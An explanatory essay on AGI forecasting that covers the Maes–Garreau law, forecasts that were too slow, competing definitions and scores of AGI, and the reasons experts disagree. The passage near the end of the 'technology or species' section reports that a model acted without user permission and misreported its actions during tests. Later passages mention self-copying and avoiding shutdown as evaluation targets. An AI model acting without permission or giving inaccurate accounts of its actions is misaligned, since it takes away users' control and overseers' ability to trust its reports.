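Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973. Learning turned out to be the way round the combinatorial explosion, because a trained network can pick out the few moves worth considering. He also dismissed the general-purpose robot as a mirage in a BBC debate with Michie and others. That judgement has held up better than almost anything the optimists said at the time. More than fifty years later, the best entry in a contest of simulated household chores scored 26 per cent.

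Counting wins and losses from this history would be unfair to the optimists, because their predictions usually come with a date and most sceptics' predictions don't. Simon was clearly wrong by 1985, but only a working machine can disprove a prediction of "never". Stuart Armstrong noticed this effect when he analysed old forecasts in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. Many people said in the early days of computing that AI was impossible, but none of them appears on his chart because they gave no date.

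Another problem is that some forecasters grade their own predictions. Kurzweil reviewed 108 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct" and only one "just wrong". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring him a "difficult and contentious exercise", since many of his predictions are loosely worded. Brooks grades his own predictions too, but his three forms leave less room for argument, which makes his list a better model for both sides.

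### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Kelly has a psychological explanation for the optimists' dates. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and live for ever. She listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. Brooks, who described the talk in a book, says the years matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

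In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kelly turned their observation into a law. He defined the point as the last year in which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and his law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall within it. If this is right, the forecasts reflect fear of death and are no guide to the technology.

Kelly's evidence was thin. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself. Only half of them, rather than "most", fell within the forecaster's lifetime, and that count assumed forecasters would live to 100, which very few people do.

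In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the idea on a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster was likely to die. If people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them, the two dates should be close together for most predictions.

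Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is close to what we would see if the predictions were unrelated to expected death. If they had been spread evenly from 30 years before it to 30 years after, 17 per cent would have fallen in that ten-year window. Armstrong's blog post describes an earlier analysis of 37 predictions, in which 6, or 16 per cent, fell in the window.

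AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test. If everyone expects to live to 80 and predicts that AI will arrive just in time to save them, a 30-year-old should predict AI in 50 years, a 50-year-old in 30 and a 70-year-old in 10. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time would then be close to −1. In a later version of the same dataset, it was −0.017, practically zero.

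Both tests looked for dates clustering just before death, the pattern Maes reported. Kelly's wording is looser and covers any date within the forecaster's lifetime. That version may well be true, but it would be weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a 40-year-old who predicts anything for twenty years' time will probably expect to live to see it.

AI Impacts defends Kelly better by pointing out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from dying, whereas uploading a mind might. The law could therefore hold for Maes's colleagues and fail for AI forecasters in general. Most AI researchers don't seem to be forecasting a rescue. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio. Researchers who based their dates on hope would presumably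 expect a better outcome.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different joke about AI, that it is always about twenty years away. A forecaster who chooses that distance gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check the forecast. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

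Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

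Armstrong then redid the analysis with the forecasters sorted by occupation.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Although the groups are small, AGI researchers favour dates 10 to 25 years away about twice as often as other AI researchers do. This makes the composition of Müller and Bostrom's sample more of a concern, since over two fifths of their replies came from AGI conferences. The correction doesn't affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which didn't use the faulty column.

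The large surveys don't closely match the joke that AI is always twenty years away. At AI@50 the median answer was more than 50 years away. In the AI Impacts series the median wait was 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. If the 2016 forecast had been right, the wait would have fallen by 8 years by then, but it fell by 27. Researchers seem to be responding to what AI can do, although they may be overreacting to the arrival of chatbots.

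### Forecasts that were too slow

Since about 2016, the forecasts that can be checked have mostly predicted progress too late, the opposite of Simon's error. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing it in 2022. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents that can finish a week of a programmer's work can probably do both already.

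The Forecasting Research Institute has found the same problem among its own forecasters. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament with 169 participants, a mixture of experts and superforecasters (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A single miss like this could be bad luck.

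The next forecasts looked too low within weeks. When the institute opened its latest survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

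The experts may have gone wrong by expecting growth to continue at its old rate when it had already sped up. They forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That is METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

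They also expected progress to slow sharply after that. The median expert gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, which implies only about one doubling every three years from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The superforecasters chose 2028. Progress may still slow that much, and it is too early to score the later forecast, but nothing in METR's data up to that point suggested such a slowdown.

These misses concern mathematics contests and software tasks, where progress has been fastest, so they don't show that the same experts expect AGI too late. A forecaster could badly underestimate progress in both and still be right that a machine able to do every office job is decades away. Simon, by contrast, expected too much too soon. He and his colleagues had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and he assumed the rest of human work would follow at about the same speed.

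## Why experts disagree

Researchers who use the same models and read the same papers still make forecasts for strong AI that differ by decades, and some think it already exists. Some of them must be misreading the evidence. But people also disagree because they define AGI differently or trust different kinds of evidence, and some have money or a reputation at stake.

### Different definitions

The comment that Chen and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. They started from a common one, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as readers noted in the discussion on Daily Nous, and argued that a system can qualify without being perfect, mastering every field, working like a brain or surpassing people. We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want to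 judge machines in the same way.

Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they considered. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Other researchers at their university found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took real people. The middle level is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs have reached the lower two levels.

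They also answered the usual objections. Language models have no body, but Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year. Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

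The answer about goals is the weakest. An oracle that acts only when asked may be intelligent, but a project manager has to decide what needs doing without being asked. That is a cognitive task, and so many jobs require it that it is hard to exclude from "almost all cognitive tasks".

Three critics, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replied in *Nature*. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The critics say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They argue that current models fall short of that standard because they lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set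 up and correct their work.

Even people who study AI's generality interpret the term "AGI" differently, so its history doesn't settle the matter. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were general though barely articulate, so on his view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, a researcher who championed AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less reading than today's models need.

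### Scoring AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace this kind of argument with a score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. Ten broad abilities are worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results.

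| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero on tasks like remembering the name of someone it "met" yesterday. Developers often work around this weakness by putting a lot of past material into each request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that they require too much computation and become too unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks. A workaround that did succeed would be good enough for strong AI in the sense of ability.

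*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that fixing the ten abilities beforehand helps because it prevents a system from passing by excelling at a few that suit it. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

The total depends heavily on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however high its other scores. GPT-5 would score 32 if storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63 if storing memories didn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90 overall and still be crippled by amnesia, so they recommend reporting all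 ten scores.

Marcus co-wrote this definition with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who disagree about a great deal were therefore able to agree on what GPT-5 could and couldn't do once they had agreed on the tests. This is good evidence that definitions cause part of the dispute, though people who agree on a score can still disagree about when strong AI will arrive. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no scores for later models.

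The next table applies four definitions to GPT-5. Only the score of 57 is a published result, and the other verdicts follow from what each definition requires.

| Definition of AGI | Does GPT-5 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, as earlier language models did |
| Chen and colleagues: has the broad competence of an individual person | Almost certainly |
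| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No, with 57 points out of 100 |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter: highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | No, because it needed people to set and check its work |

Two people could agree on every fact about GPT-5, including what it could do for an employer, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

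Some prominent claims about AGI don't define it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and says that no generally accepted test exists.

Later that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), for now the new term covers exactly what the old one covers in federal law. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set, so a film recommender would count. The day after the order, the governor of California told state agencies to keep using "artificial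 intelligence".

### A technology or a new species

People also compare AI with different things. Someone who thinks of AI as a general technology like electricity will expect it to spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a new species will expect it to act for itself and spread without people choosing to adopt it, as rats did.

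*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar split in a survey of 111 AI experts, which asked which AI safety concepts they knew and how they reacted to arguments about catastrophic risk. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the pattern by saying that those who see AI as a tool give low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, while those who see it as an agent give high ones.

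These comparisons affect how people interpret new evidence. Marcus and his co-authors cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and treat it as evidence that the systems aren't generally intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow gains even from very capable systems, so for them a small effect is weak evidence about intelligence.

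According to Infobae, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because in tests the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and didn't always report its actions accurately. This could be a defect in a tool or the behaviour of an agent with its own way of doing things, and the incident alone doesn't favour either description.

But neither comparison settles whether strong AI is achievable. The oracle that Chen and colleagues describe would be both generally intelligent and a tool. Kelly has compared AI with electrification and also predicted hundreds of new species of mind, so a person can hold both views. The choice between them matters more for judging how quickly AI will change the world and how dangerous it will be.

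### Measured trends or a theory of minds

Some people are persuaded mainly by trends, such as the steady rise of Epoch AI's index, and are willing to extrapolate from them. Others want an explanation of how minds work before they believe that these trends lead to a general mind. The two groups can therefore draw different conclusions from the same chart.

A trend can be useful before anyone can explain it, as tide tables were to sailors for centuries before Isaac Newton explained the tides. But a table for one harbour was no help in a harbour where nobody had measured the water, and a chart of benchmark scores is similarly limited to the abilities that were tested. The 2026 paper *What General Intelligence Requires* argues that available benchmarks don't assess everything general intelligence needs, so better scores can't show that a system has it.

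Marcus and his co-authors argue that a system can produce the right output by the wrong process. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without them. The pigeons could sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people in general. Language models may likewise do well on a test by using a method that fails elsewhere.

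Their evidence includes a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence about a source was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This is a weakness that would matter to an editor. However, the researchers found it by observing behaviour under harder conditions, so it is a reason to run better tests and doesn't show that tests of behaviour can't work.

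Tim Maudlin made a more general version of the point in the Daily Nous discussion. In a shop, we can tell at a glance that something is a piece of fruit. A glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit and that we might be looking at some. He thinks knowing how engineers built a language model should make us similarly cautious about inferring intelligence from what it writes.

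Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*. He says that statistical prediction of the next token already explains everything a language model does, so nobody needs to suppose it is intelligent. He would accept as evidence of AGI only behaviour that the system's known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

A machine whose builders understand it could never meet that standard. It would also be odd to say that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists finished explaining the brain. Vannacci can reply that our concept of intelligence comes from humans, but this concerns what to call a machine rather than what it can do. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

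Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is false, Chen and colleagues may be wrong to call a language model intelligent, but Searle raises that question and Kelly does not.

### Field, region and employer

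Experts may disagree because those in different disciplines know different things. In Field's survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

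Sceptics might worry more if they read more about AI safety, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and some sceptics may have found the arguments so unconvincing that they stopped early. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. Field's questions were also about danger, and somebody can think strong AI is near but harmless.

The largest known difference between groups of researchers on feasibility is regional. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers from Asia estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years, while researchers from North America estimated the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict the answers. Both groups published at the same conferences, so lack of access to the research probably doesn't explain the 44-year gap.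 The survey didn't establish the cause.

Discipline seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in the dispute over the *Nature* comment. Its four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, concluded that AGI exists. Marcus and his two co-authors, who come from computer science, behavioural science and cognitive science, concluded in their reply that it doesn't. Seven people are far too few to measure the effect of a discipline, but computer scientists and people who study minds were on both sides.

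Researchers who attend AGI conferences expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers, and the heads of AI companies expect it sooner still. Working on AGI may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on it. People at the same company can also disagree. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still calling AGI an extremely vague term shortly before his colleague Brockman announced the AGI era.

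### Money, faith and moving goalposts

吴 argues that declaring AGI serves a commercial purpose. Brockman's phrase presented a product launch as a historic moment, and Huang used his announcement to stress how much computing power Nvidia had contributed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

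Doubters have interests too. A well-known sceptic who changed his mind would have to explain years of articles arguing the opposite. Mikhail Belkin, who also co-wrote the *Nature* comment, thinks many people resist its conclusion because it threatens the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent.

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker stands to gain from making it, though that doesn't make it false. Suppose that Huang would be 90 per cent likely to announce AGI if it had arrived and 80 per cent likely if it hadn't. Someone who had put the probability at 50 per cent should raise it only to 53 per cent after hearing him. A statement that costs the speaker money is more informative. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its decision to hold the model back is fairly good evidence that the problems it described were real.

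Kelly compares belief in superhuman AI to the Rapture and cargo cults, in effect charging that it is religious. But an astronomer who predicted a large asteroid strike would also sound like a prophet of doom, and we would check the orbit rather than the astronomer's psychology. Researchers have tested only one part of Kelly's charge, the Maes–Garreau law, and found little support for it.

Sceptics, in turn, are accused of moving the goalposts. Musser writes that after every advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and humans apart. He adds that AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", and Marcus accuses Chen's side of moving the goalpost closer.

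Changing the test is sometimes the right response. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. When a computer that could do nothing else beat the world champion in 1997, they learned that chess was a poor test of generality, and they were right to drop it. But if someone predicts that machines will never write a decent essay, and machines then write one, the prediction was wrong even if that person now says essays were never important. Their new test may still be a good one, but they should trust their next prediction less.

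The remedy is to choose the test in advance. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI has general intelligence, as AGI Society explains. Neither man can easily change the list after seeing the results, whatever his motives.

### Trying to change each other's minds

If experts disagreed mainly because they had read different things, sharing their evidence should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI read each other's arguments, debate them and look for future events that would change their minds. The results appeared in 2024, with a summary in the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and later in a journal article, *Belief updating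 in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The concerned group, all experts on AI or other existential risks, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and narrow the gap. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

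The groups agreed much more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas. The sceptics in this study therefore expected powerful AI to be built but doubted that it would cause a catastrophe. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

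The institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to different views about the long-term future and about which side has the burden of proof. The sceptics thought extraordinary predictions needed strong evidence, because drastic changes are rare and usually slow. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. But it does make it unlikely that the two sides disagree because they don't know each other's arguments.

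### What new evidence could settle

New evidence could settle much of the argument about trends. If time horizons stopped growing while spending on AI continued to rise, people who had extrapolated the trend would have to explain why. If a system learned an unfamiliar job over several months without forgetting its old skills, the score of zero for long-term memory would no longer support the sceptics. Data on how quickly firms adopt capable systems, and on how often those systems pursue aims nobody gave them, could also narrow the dispute over comparisons.

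People can avoid disagreeing about what "AGI" ought to mean by saying which definition they are using, even though no experiment can settle the question. The dispute over whether intelligence requires the right inner process is harder to avoid. On Maudlin's view, no amount of good work by a machine is enough by itself to show that it is intelligent. Commercial interests will remain, but independent tests reduce the need to rely on anyone's claims.

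Of the causes of disagreement that evidence can in principle resolve, different starting points are the hardest to resolve. Suppose both groups in the 2023 study saw evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The concerned group should raise its estimate from 20 per cent to 71, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12 per cent to about 1.2. Both groups would have responded correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before. The evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming to bring the sceptics up to 20 per cent, where the concerned group began.
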